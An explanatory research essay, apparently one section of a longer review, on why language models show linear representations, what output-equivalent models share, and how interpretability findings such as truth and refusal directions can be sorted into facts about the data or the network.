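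For example, suppose the unembeddings of four words have three coordinates. The first two affect the outputs, but the third doesn't, because every embedding is zero in that coordinate. The table shows what PCA would plot for two sizes of the third coordinate.

| Word | First two coordinates | Sign of the third | Plot if the third is ±10 | Plot if the third is ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "easy" | (−1, −0.5) | + | (10, −1) | (−1, −0.5) |
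| "easiest" | (1, −0.5) | − | (−10, 1) | (1, −0.5) |
| "lucky" | (−1, 0.5) | − | (−10, −1) | (−1, 0.5) |
| "luckiest" | (1, 0.5) | + | (10, 1) | (1, 0.5) |

The two models have the same outputs, but their plots differ. When the third coordinate is large, it becomes the first principal component, and the two steps in the plot are (−20, 2) and (20, 2). When it is small, PCA leaves it out, and both steps are (2, 0).

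Published plots tend to look like the last column, so Marconato and colleagues conclude that the free components must be small in the plotted models and that something other than the outputs influences which models training produces.

This evidence is suggestive, but it isn't a conclusive refutation. Researchers choose which words to plot and are more likely to publish the plots that show a pattern. Marconato and colleagues cite two examples, but one of them, Marks and Tegmark's plots of true and false statements, uses vectors from inside the network, which the theorem doesn't cover. The argument also requires the models to have room for free components.

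### Diversity at the widths people use

A diverse model has no free components, so all equivalent models with the same d share parallelism in the full space. Parallel steps also remain parallel under PCA, as in any linear projection, unless they shrink to a point. Marconato and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation, and the ranks that Carlini and colleagues measured make it a good one, since the larger models use all or nearly all of their width.

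The weaker condition on embeddings is also useful for the many models that apply LayerNorm before the output matrix. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, so the differences between embeddings span at most d − 1 dimensions, and these models fail the older version of the condition. LayerNorm then adds a learned constant vector, which restores the missing dimension for the embeddings themselves. Carlini and colleagues detected the missing dimension in GPT-2 and Pythia, and found none missing in LLaMA, whose normalization doesn't subtract the average.

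GPT-2 Small barely satisfies the diversity condition. At ordinary precision, it behaves like a model with 757 coordinates. Higher precision shows that all 768 are in use, but the smallest dozen or so singular values are far below the rest.

Diversity also guarantees less than the plots show, because parallelism in real models is approximate. Suppose two steps are (2, 0, 0.01) and (2, 0, −0.01). An equivalent model could multiply the third coordinate of every unembedding by 1,000 and divide that of every embedding by the same amount. Its steps would be (2, 0, 10) and (2, 0, −10), which are far from parallel. Diversity allows this ordinary matrix swap. To explain why approximate parallelism is so often visible, we also need to explain why trained models avoid such extreme scalings.

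### Final normalization and tied weights

The architecture could be one reason. As Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) explain in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, virtually all widely used language models normalize the final hidden state before applying the output matrix. In the simplest version, the model rescales the vector to a fixed length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain. The rescaled vectors lie on a sphere, which the gain and the output matrix turn into a high-dimensional ellipse.

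This restricts the matrix swap, although the argument here is an inference, not a published theorem about linear properties. If the gains are counted as part of the unembeddings, every embedding has length 1. When two diverse models of this kind have the same outputs and the same d, a matrix A relates their embeddings, and A must keep their length at 1. With enough different texts, only rotations and reflections can do that. This takes at least d(d + 1)/2 texts, or about 8.4 million for a model with 4,096 coordinates. The matrix from the "yes" and "no" example, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), could not relate two such models, because it sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), which has length 1.41.

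Angles are identifiable within this narrower class, although they are not in general. Carlini and colleagues reached a matching result from an attacker's perspective. They constructed pairs of transformers with identical outputs, using a matrix that could be any invertible one if the network had no normalization layers. With normalization, the matrix also had to preserve lengths.

The result applies to unembeddings that include the gains. The stored rows of the output matrix do not include them, and two equivalent models can divide the same scores differently between gains and rows. The normalization also contains a small constant that prevents division by zero, so the lengths are not exactly equal. A wider model can avoid the restriction by using spare coordinates to make up the required length.

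Normalization rules out the factor of 1,000 in the previous example, provided the gains are included. It doesn't constrain the free third coordinate of "easy" and "lucky", because it applies to embeddings, not to unembeddings.

Tied weights are another restriction. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens, so a free component in an unembedding also changes the network's input. This seems unlikely to exclude many equivalent models in principle, since a sufficiently flexible network could learn to ignore the extra component, but it might make some of them much harder to reach by training.

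### What a penalty on norms removes

Most training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. Marconato and colleagues mention the training algorithm as a possible influence but don't work out an example, so the calculations below are again inference.

In their model with three tokens, the first coordinate has no effect on the outputs. We penalize the sum of the squares of all entries in the embeddings and unembeddings. All four versions below have the same outputs.

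| Version | Embeddings of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Unembeddings of y₀, y₁, y₂ | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate squared | (1, 0), (4, 1), (9, 2) | (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 108 |
| Original | (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) | (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 24 |
| First coordinate removed | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, −1 | 7 |
| Remaining coordinate rescaled | 0, 0.80, 1.59 | 0, 1.26, −1.26 | 6.32 |

The same thing happens in any model. An embedding is the sum of its projection onto M and a perpendicular remainder, so its squared length is the sum of their squared lengths. Dropping the remainder lowers the penalty and leaves the log-odds unchanged. The same argument applies to the unembeddings, with N in place of M, after one subtracts their average. A model with the smallest penalty for its outputs therefore has no free components.

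The last row shows that the penalty also discourages unbalanced scaling. Multiplying the unembeddings in the third row by 1,000 and dividing the embeddings by 1,000 would raise the sum from 7 to about two million. Among all factorizations of a table, the one with the smallest sum of squares is unique up to a rotation or reflection, so an exact penalty of this kind would also make angles identifiable.

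The calculation fits the output matrix better than the embeddings, because real weight decay affects the embeddings only indirectly, through the network's weights, and the final normalization fixes their length. The gradient of the loss with respect to an unembedding is a weighted sum of embeddings, so gradient descent never changes the part of the unembedding that is perpendicular to every embedding, except in a model with tied weights, where the input side can change it. Without weight decay, that part keeps its initial value, which is harmless if it started small. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, it shrinks by 0.003% per step, leaving about 5% after 100,000 steps. This shrinkage would remove the free coordinate that could have hidden that the steps from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest" are parallel.

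A penalty also affects the first premise of the argument. Suppose one of two tokens never follows a text, and the log-odds of the other are the product of a single embedding coordinate f and an unembedding difference g. A penalty of 0.0005(f² + g²) keeps the log-odds from growing forever. They stop at about 6.9, which leaves the impossible token with a probability of 0.001. An optimum now exists, but it isn't the true distribution, and two models trained with different penalties would have different optima.

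Together, these restrictions could make tenable a weaker form of the hypothesis that only shared properties are widespread, in which a widespread property must hold in every equivalent model that training can produce. This version is hard to refute unless we can identify those models without looking at their geometry, since we could otherwise explain any widespread property by saying that training favors it. We could test it by training models that differ only in their weight decay and the size of their initial unembeddings. If these settings are responsible, parallel steps should be harder to see in PCA plots of the models with no decay and large initial values, even when the log-odds of the word pairs are just as close to proportional.

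## Explaining why linear structure arises at all

Identifiability doesn't explain why any model has linear structure. An *emergence account* is a proposed explanation of why training produces it. Some accounts start from hidden concepts that generate the text, others from statistics about which words occur together, and others from the mathematics of training. These accounts also explain different linear properties, so evidence for one doesn't always support another.

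### Hidden concepts

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues treat text as the product of hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as royalty and gender. Each token stands for one combination of concepts, so "king" reveals both "royal" and "male". A text fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The probability of a next token is the probability of its combination, given the concepts the text fixes.

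The argument starts from the strong assumption that, whenever a text leaves the gender open, the log-odds of a female word against its male counterpart are the same for every such text and every pair of words. The differences g("queen") − g("king") and g("woman") − g("man") then have the same dot product with the embedding of every such text. They can differ only in directions orthogonal to all these embeddings, and once we project those directions out, they are equal.

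The assumption holds if all concepts are independent, but real text often violates it. "The nurse smiled at the other" and "The general smiled at the other" both leave the second person's gender open, yet the odds of "woman" against "man" may well differ between them. Jiang and colleagues accept that the assumption is too strict for language and offer another argument that doesn't need it.

### What gradient descent adds

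That argument concerns texts that do fix the gender. If a text fixes it as female, "king" has probability zero in the argument's model of language. A next-token predictor can only approach zero, by making the log-odds of "queen" against "king" ever larger, and likewise for "woman" against "man".

Let w₁ be the embedding of a text that fixes only that the gender is female, and w₀ that of a text that fixes only that it is male. Write Δ for the unembedding of a female word minus that of its male counterpart. Training should make Δ·w₁ large and Δ·w₀ very negative. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem by giving each pair of words the loss

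exp(−Δ·w₁) + exp(Δ·w₀).

This is a classification problem with two data points, and it is the same for every pair of words. If w₁ and w₀ stay fixed, then by a known theorem gradient descent turns Δ toward the direction that separates them by the widest margin, regardless of Δ's starting value. The differences for all pairs therefore become parallel.

For example, let w₁ be (2, 1) and w₀ be (−2, 1). Suppose the difference for "king" and "queen" starts at (0, 1) and the one for "man" and "woman" starts at the opposite vector, (0, −1). With small steps, gradient descent increases the first coordinate of both without limit and shrinks the second toward zero. When the first coordinate reaches 4, the differences are about (4, 0.16) and (4, −0.16), which are 4.5 degrees apart. The odds of a word of the wrong gender are then about 1 to 3,000.

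If the embeddings are also trained, and all the vectors start out orthogonal and equal in length, w₁ − w₀ also aligns with the word differences. This could explain why ordinary angles in trained models sometimes reflect meaning, even though the outputs do not determine those angles.

Jiang and colleagues simulated three to seven concepts with randomly drawn dependencies between them, so the strict assumption about log-odds generally failed. The steps for the same concept still had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2-7B, they computed the average difference between the embeddings of French and Spanish versions of the same sentences. This average was more similar to the French–Spanish differences between word unembeddings than to the differences for unrelated concepts, but the similarities were much lower than in the simulations.

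The theorem covers only one isolated part of training, and it requires words that are practically impossible given the text. It also applies to every concept in the model in the same way, so it doesn't explain why some concepts would fail to become linear.

### Embeddings as probabilities of concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, also assume hidden concepts, but they try to work out what an embedding contains. Their concepts can have any finite number of values and can depend on one another in any way. Once we know the concepts, the text tells us nothing more about the next token, so

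p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x),

where c runs over all combinations of concept values.

Their theorem assumes that a next-token predictor reproduces this distribution exactly and has d linearly independent differences between unembeddings. Its embeddings then satisfy

f(x) = A log p(c | x) + b − r(x).

Here log p(c | x) is the list of log-probabilities of all combinations after the text x. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for every text, and r(x) is an error term. According to the theorem, r(x) is zero if the text and the next token together always reveal the concepts. Under further conditions, it is close to zero if they nearly do.

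In the simplest case, the token alone reveals the concepts. Suppose the only concept is whether a text is in English or Italian. English texts continue with "Rome" 1% of the time and never with "Roma", while Italian texts continue with "Roma" 2% of the time and never with "Rome". If a text is English with probability 0.9, "Rome" has probability 0.009 and "Roma" 0.002. The log-odds of "Rome" against "Roma" are then log 4.5, which equals the log-odds of English against Italian (log 9) plus a constant (log 0.5). Since an embedding is a linear function of d log-odds, it is also a linear function of the log-probabilities of concepts, plus a constant.

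Marconato and colleagues' theorem relates the embeddings of equivalent models to each other, and it holds however the text was generated, even if no concepts lie behind it. Liu and colleagues' theorem relates a single model's embeddings to the hidden variables that generated the text. If its assumptions were true, it would explain linear structure in that model without comparing it to another, but we can't check them because we can't observe the hidden variables.

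The assumptions are also stronger than they appear. The logarithms are finite only if every combination of concepts has a positive probability given the text. In that case, a text and a token can reveal the concepts only if the token alone does, which is close to what Jiang and colleagues assume.

When the error is only close to zero, the theorem needs p(c | x, yᵢ) and p(c | x, y₀) to be nearly equal for the tokens that determine the embedding. By Bayes' rule, the difference between their logarithms is

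log [ p(yᵢ | c) / p(y₀ | c) ] − log [ p(yᵢ | x) / p(y₀ | x) ].

The first term doesn't depend on the text, so if the difference is nearly zero for every combination and every text, the log-odds in the second term are nearly the same after all texts. The embedding then has very little to represent. Liu and colleagues describe the condition as applying to the combinations relevant to a text, and restricting it this way might avoid the problem.

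The matrix A of the linear transformation has d rows and a column for every combination of concept values, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations. So in general we can't recover the probability of every combination from the embedding, although the conference abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* calls the transformation invertible.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2 and Pythia using 27 concepts, each with matched pairs of words. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on the vectors for its pairs. The classifier's weights aligned with the differences between that concept's paired vectors, but not with the differences for other concepts. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because the weights of a classifier trained to separate the members of a pair tend to align with their difference whether or not the theorem holds, and unrelated directions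 in thousands of dimensions are usually almost orthogonal.

### Which words occur together

An older explanation comes from research on word vectors. Suppose that the dot product of two word vectors v approximates the logarithm of how much more often the words occur together than they would by chance. For any nearby word z,

(v_king − v_queen)·v_z ≈ log [ p(z | king) / p(z | queen) ].

If "he" is five times as common near "king" as near "queen", and also five times as common near "man" as near "woman", the vector differences king − queen and man − woman have the same dot product with the vector for "he". If the ratios match for every other word too, the two differences have the same projection onto the span of those words' vectors.

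Jiang and colleagues place their log-odds argument in this tradition. They describe a 2016 model by Arora and colleagues in which a hidden vector drifts continuously over a sphere as the text proceeds. Allen and Hospedales (2019) instead start from paraphrase, where several words together mean the same as one word, as "royal" and "man" might mean "king". *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Korchinski and colleagues (2025) among those who trace linear structure in word vectors to features of the data.

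The argument carries over to next-token predictors if we replace the nearby word z with the whole preceding text x. By Bayes' rule, log [p(x | y₁) / p(x | y₀)] equals the log-odds of y₁ against y₀ after x, minus a term that does not depend on x. If this ratio is the same for "queen" against "king" as for "woman" against "man" for every x, then the two log-odds differ by the same constant after every text. The unembedding differences are then equal except for a part that adds this constant to the log-odds.

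This account explains the geometry by a regularity in the text, so it can fail when that regularity doesn't hold. For instance, "queen" often occurs near "bee", but "woman" doesn't. The account also doesn't explain why text has so many matching ratios. Hidden concepts are one possible explanation.

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves another link between text and geometry: the distance between two tokens' unembeddings reflects how different their contexts are. The bound has an error term of √(ε/p), where ε is the model's average prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer token. If ε is one in a million, the error is 0.1 when the rarer token makes up one in 10,000 tokens of text, but 1 when it makes up one in a million. The measure of difference between contexts runs from 0 to 1, so an error of 1 makes the bound useless.

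The bound thus gives a reason why rare words might have less orderly vectors. But it concerns distances, so it doesn't imply that the steps between pairs of words are parallel. Its constants also have to depend on the particular model, because the matrix swap changes distances without affecting predictions.

Symmetries in the statistics can produce other shapes. Suppose the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that January and March are as closely associated as June and August. Each row of a table of these associations is then the previous row shifted by one place. The table's eigenvectors are waves around the year. If the slowest wave is the strongest, ignoring the constant eigenvector, the best two coordinates for the months are a cosine and a sine, which place the twelve months on a circle.

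The same kind of explanation therefore covers both parallel steps and circles. Language models also represent some features as spirals, and Lee and colleagues list numbers in addition problems and the periodic table as examples.

### A direction for truth

Linear probes can often separate true statements from false ones across many subjects, although next-token training never labels statements as true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is because true statements tend to occur near true statements, and false ones near false ones. If a text has just claimed that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can better predict the rest of the text by assigning a higher probability to "flat" as a description of the Earth.

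One test of this idea used artificial sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are many possible attributes, knowing whether a sequence is correct or random lowers the loss on the last token by −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ). This is 0.69 when half the sequences are correct and 0.056 when 99% are.

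In a transformer with a single layer, the truth direction arises as follows:

1. For the subject, the layer adds the attribute it has memorized and subtracts the subject itself.
2. For the attribute, it adds the subject to which that attribute belongs and subtracts the attribute.
3. After a true statement, these terms largely cancel. After a false one, they remain and make the vector longer.
4. Normalization rescales the vector to a fixed length, which shrinks everything else in the longer vector.

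For instance, suppose one coordinate is always 1 and the rest of the vector has length 0 after a true statement and 2 after a false one. Once the vector is rescaled to length 1, the constant coordinate is 1 for true statements and about 0.45 for false ones, so a linear probe can tell them apart. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without normalization, no linear boundary separates true statements from false ones in this network.

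A one-layer network memorized the facts within 1,000 batches when all its weights were trained on 512 subjects, with 99% of sequences true. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. Small transformers trained on ordinary sentences, one relation at a time, also memorized facts before separating true from false.

It is less clear that real text has the required pattern. In a collection of news articles, 2.1% of events had the label "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had it about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels follow FactBank, an older collection, where such labels mark events that a text presents as not having happened, so a truthful report that nobody died would count as "certain-false".

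A test on Llama-3-8B gives more direct support. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable when a sentence followed two false statements than when it followed two true ones. This shows that the model adjusts to false context, but not that it uses the same mechanism as the small network. Ravfogel and colleagues describe that network as a proof of concept and expect that other mechanisms could also produce a truth direction.

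Truth directions can also depend on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in Gemma 3 that separated factual from nonfactual answers before a conversation began. After a conversation in which the model appeared to claim consciousness, factual answers to questions about its consciousness fell on the nonfactual side and vice versa, while answers about basic science mostly stayed on their original sides. The mechanism above compares a statement with a memorized fact, so it doesn't obviously predict this reversal. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts to a role the conversation sets up.

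### The course of training

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, work out exactly how parallel steps develop in a simple two-layer linear network trained on data with two concepts, shape and color. They measure how linear the shape concept is by the cosine similarity between the step from circles to squares among red objects and the same step among blue objects. The similarity is 1 if the two steps are parallel.

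This cosine similarity depends on two parts of the representation. The *shape part* separates squares from circles. The *interaction part* separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles, which makes the effect of shape depend on color. If ν is the strength of the interaction part divided by that of the shape part, the similarity is (1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

During training, the strength λ of each part grows at the rate

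2γλλ_xλ_y / (1 + γλ)²,

where λ_x and λ_y are the part's strengths in the inputs and in the targets, and a larger γ means a weaker penalty on the output weights. Once λ is large, the rate is roughly 2λ_xλ_y / (γλ). The square of λ then grows in proportion to λ_xλ_y, so λ itself is proportional to √(λ_xλ_y). The cosine similarity therefore approaches

(1 − √(ν_xν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_xν_y)),

where ν_x and ν_y are the ratios for the inputs and the targets. If ν_x is 1 and ν_y is 0.25, the final similarity is only 0.33. If the targets give shape and color separately, ν_y is zero and the steps become parallel no matter how tangled the inputs are.

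The similarity also affects how well a probe for shape trained on red objects works on blue ones. With Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is a quarter of the distance between squares and circles, Yang and colleagues' formula gives an error rate on blue objects of 2% at a similarity of 1, 16% at 0.5, and 50% at 0.

Yang and colleagues' theorem, unlike Jiang and colleagues', allows the steps to be imperfectly parallel when training ends. This fits results from an image network, where the similarity between steps rose and fell during training and leveled off well below 1. Yang and colleagues also extend the theory to nonlinear networks and find that nonlinearities make the steps less parallel. They report evidence of this effect in the language model Gemma 4.

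The exact solution requires squared-error loss, equally common classes and an output layer that is always optimal for the current representation. A language model satisfies none of these conditions exactly, so the formula is better as a guide to what to look for than as a prediction about a particular model.

### Frequency in the training text

The clearest evidence on which relations become linear comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues' *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). They counted how often a relation's subjects and answers, such as "France" and "Paris", occurred together in a model's training text, and compared the counts with how linear the relation was.

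They built a linear relational embedding (LRE) for each of 24 factual relations from Hernandez and colleagues' collection, and measured each LRE's quality by how often edits to the subject's hidden state succeeded. They counted a relation as nearly perfectly linear if more than 90% of the edits succeeded. They could reconstruct the training batches for the two OLMo models, so they searched about two trillion tokens and repeated the test at eight points during training. For GPT-J, they had only counts for the complete training collection.

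The average number of times that a relation's subjects and answers occurred together correlated with the success rate at 0.82. The correlations with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) and of the answers alone (0.59) were lower. Above a certain average count, relations were consistently close to linear:

| Model | Training text | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dolma | 1,000 co-occurrences |
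| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | The Pile | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | Dolma | 4,000 |

Relations with enough co-occurrences were linear no matter when in training they reached the threshold, even at the first checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens. Some rarer relations were linear too, so the thresholds are not strict requirements.

A model can also complete a relation accurately without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time when given five examples, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Each star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average. For eight commonsense relations, such as the color of a fruit, the correlation with frequency was weaker, at 0.42. Merullo and colleagues suggest that co-occurrence may be a poor measure of how often text expresses such relations.

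They then tried the reverse, inferring word counts from the quality of the linear maps. They trained a regression on one model whose training data they knew and applied it to the other, using only relations the regression had not seen. The table gives the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count.

| Count to predict | Model tested | Using LRE quality | Using the model's probabilities and accuracy | Always guessing the average |
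|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | GPT-J | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Answer alone | OLMo-7B | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Subject with answer | GPT-J | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Subject with answer | OLMo-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

LRE quality is most useful for estimating how often answers occur in GPT-J's training text. For estimating how often subjects and answers occur together in OLMo's training text, it is no real improvement on guessing the average. Individual estimates can also be far off. In a test on GPT-J, the regression estimated that "Princess Diana" occurred 5,826 times when the subject was Prince William and 131 times when it was Prince Harry, but the true count was 27,094.

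The study's main limitation is that it is observational. Merullo and colleagues couldn't afford to retrain a large model on data with different word counts, so they do not claim that frequency causes linearity. Frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as the number of possible answers, which Hernandez and colleagues had suspected was the obstacle to linearity.

### Comparing the accounts

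| Account | What becomes linear | When it can fail | Effect of frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal log-odds (Jiang and colleagues) | Steps between paired words | The odds vary between texts or pairs | None |
| Gradient descent (Jiang and colleagues) | Steps between paired words, and between texts | Training is too short | Rare words align more slowly |
| Log-probabilities of concepts (Liu and colleagues) | Embeddings as a function of concept probabilities | Tokens don't reveal the concepts | None |
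| Words that occur together | Steps between paired words | Ratios don't match, or the statistics favor a curve | Rare words have noisier statistics |
| Truth in context (Ravfogel and colleagues) | Boundary between true and false | Truth doesn't cluster, or the model hasn't memorized the facts | Rare facts are harder to memorize |
| Exact solution (Yang and colleagues) | Steps between group averages | Inputs and targets both contain interactions | Not covered, since classes are equally common |

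None of these accounts derives the property that Merullo and colleagues measured, an affine map from a subject's hidden state to the state that produces the answer. Parallel steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" don't imply that a single affine map takes every country to its capital. The frequency result therefore tests these accounts only by analogy.

The accounts based on hidden concepts don't easily explain why a model represents countries' capitals linearly but not companies' chief executives, since both are arbitrary facts that the model has to memorize for each subject. How often the pairs of subject and answer occur in text is a more promising explanation.

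The gradient-descent account allows for frequency to matter. If the words in the earlier example received a hundredth as much training, their differences would be about 29 degrees apart instead of 4.5. But the alignment improves gradually with training, and the account doesn't explain why a relation should need a thousand co-occurrences.

Co-occurrence statistics also fit in part. The random error in a count of 21 is about 22%, compared with 3% for a count of 1,000, so a model has less reliable evidence about rare pairs. But OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B both learned from Dolma, and the smaller model needed about four times as many co-occurrences. Statistics of the text alone can't explain that difference, so a full account also has to include the model's capacity or how quickly it learns. (With only three models, we can't be sure that size is the reason.)

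Training small models on artificial facts would better distinguish between the explanations. A researcher could vary how often each subject occurs with its answer while keeping the number of possible answers fixed, and then do the reverse. If frequency is the cause, relations should become linear at similar frequencies regardless of how many possible answers they have. If the number of answers is the obstacle, relations with many answers should stay nonlinear even when every pair appears thousands of times in the training data.

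## Telling facts about the network from facts about its training data

If every distribution-equivalent model has a property, one could in principle compute it from next-token probabilities alone. For example, someone with only a diverse model's full next-token probabilities could train a probe on d of its log-odds and match the accuracy of any linear probe on its final embeddings. A researcher who finds an accurate linear probe on those embeddings has therefore learned something about the distribution, but nothing specific to that network.

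The learned distribution can also differ from the training text. A model may fit the text poorly, and developers usually fine-tune it after the initial training, which changes its responses. A linear property might therefore come from the text, from fine-tuning, or from the internal arrangement of one network.

### A procedure for sorting findings

The results on identifiability suggest the following steps:

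1. Restate the finding as a relation between log-odds, and say which texts it covers. If this works, the finding describes the learned distribution.
2. If it doesn't work, look for the finding in models with other random seeds, sizes and architectures, using the same method of measurement each time.
3. If the finding describes the learned distribution, check whether the training text has the same regularity or whether fine-tuning introduced it.

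Suppose a chat model starts its refusals with "Sorry" and its other replies with "Sure", and a researcher finds a direction in the final embeddings that separates the requests the model refuses from the rest. The log-odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" after a request x are f(x)·(g("Sorry") − g("Sure")), so the difference between the two unembeddings gives such a direction. The researcher could have predicted the finding from the replies. The researcher can also compute the same log-odds in the base model, the version before fine-tuning. If they don't separate the requests there, fine-tuning created the separation.

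Later layers can undo even nonlinear changes to a middle layer, so only tests on other networks can show whether a refusal direction found there is general. If it appears in one training run out of ten, it is probably an accident of the starting weights. If it appears in every run with one architecture and in none with another, the architecture is the likely reason. Even perfect agreement between runs would establish only what Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability, not that the direction matches a real variable behind the text.

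Failing to restate a property in terms of log-odds proves little, because someone else might find a way. Proving that no restatement exists requires two models with the same outputs, only one of which has the property. The matrix swap provides such a pair for angles.

Comparing a model with its training text is also difficult because most long passages occur only once, so there are no frequencies to compare with the model's probabilities. A researcher can instead use short contexts that occur thousands of times, or compare base and fine-tuned models. Valer and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so their results don't show whether the linear structure they found existed before fine-tuning.

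### One picture, two networks

Networks that behave the same can differ internally by much more than a change of coordinates. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the center, and returns the pixel's color. A single image therefore shows a network's behavior on all inputs, so it is easy to check that the two networks agree. One can also draw each neuron's activation as an image and see the skull take shape layer by layer.

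The original skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users picked parents from 15 images at a time, and the program mutated the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network without changing what it computes. They then trained the same architecture from random weights with gradient descent, and it reproduced the image almost perfectly.

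In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons produce an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only at the output, after 12 layers. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas in the trained network it only distorts the picture.

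The symmetry of the skull is a fact about the outputs, since the color at (x, y) is nearly the same as at (−x, y). The outputs don't reveal whether the network uses the same weights for both halves, which is a fact about the network. Sharing weights affects what happens when they change, as they do in any further training. Kumar and colleagues argue that the evolved network would therefore be easier to build on, for example to draw new faces. The results of changing single weights are indirect evidence for this.

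Kumar and colleagues still found the contrast when they looked at principal components and when they changed the weights in random directions. This is evidence against the possibility that the trained network also has tidy features that are just not lined up with its neurons. A more serious limitation is that they analyzed only three Picbreeder images in depth and compared networks that came from very different search methods. The comparison shows that networks with equal outputs can differ greatly inside, but it doesn't show how different two language models would be if developers trained them in the same way.

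Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models also use separate mechanisms where one would do. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but was wrong every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This difference is visible in the outputs, so it is a property of GPT-3's output distribution. But they point out that a larger model could answer both questions correctly and still use separate mechanisms, which only an internal test could detect.

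### Many explanations of one network

Even complete access to a network may not single out one explanation of what it does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations from two directions.

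They began with the network, listing its subnetworks, or *circuits*, and finding 85 that compute XOR correctly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, without contradicting its activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also began with an algorithm and looked for neurons that hold its intermediate results. They tested each candidate with an *interchange intervention*, in which they ran the network on one input, replaced the chosen neurons' values with their values for another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly. There were 159 ways to place them in the network, not counting placements that are special cases of others.

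Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

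All these explanations are about the same weights, so the ambiguity comes from tests that are too easy to pass, not from differences between distribution-equivalent models. Some of it may be harmless, since a network can compute the same gate in two places, and then both placements are correct. But it still affects the second step of the procedure, because if two networks each have thousands of valid explanations, some may well match by chance. Finding the same circuit in several networks is good evidence only if the test rejects most candidates.

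### Maps that can match anything

The tests become even easier to pass if a researcher may first transform the network's vectors. An *alignment map* is an invertible function that describes a layer's vector in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of the new coordinates between two inputs, maps the result back, and runs the rest of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, one can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs always produce different vectors at the layer. Roughly, because these vectors differ, a flexible enough map can assign each one whatever intermediate result the algorithm requires.

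Sutter and colleagues studied the task of completing sentences like "When Ann and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Ann". Using nonlinear maps, they matched an algorithm for this task to randomly initialized language models with 100% accuracy, even though such models can't do it. In other experiments, the match was over 80% accurate for small networks with random weights.

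Requiring the maps to be linear avoids the problem, but the analysis then assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be, though they did find that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. An untrained network is therefore a useful control. If the same method, with maps of the same complexity, works equally well on random weights, its success is not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

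### Properties that change during a conversation

The first step of the procedure is to identify which texts a finding covers, which can matter a great deal. For example, Lampinen and colleagues found a truth direction in Gemma 3 that reversed for questions about consciousness after a conversation on that topic.

Researchers answered each yes-or-no question both ways and recorded the network's vector at each answer. They then trained a linear probe to tell factual answers from nonfactual ones, using generic questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Next, they preceded the questions with a short exchange in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and asks for false answers. After a few examples, the probe's classifications on new questions reversed.

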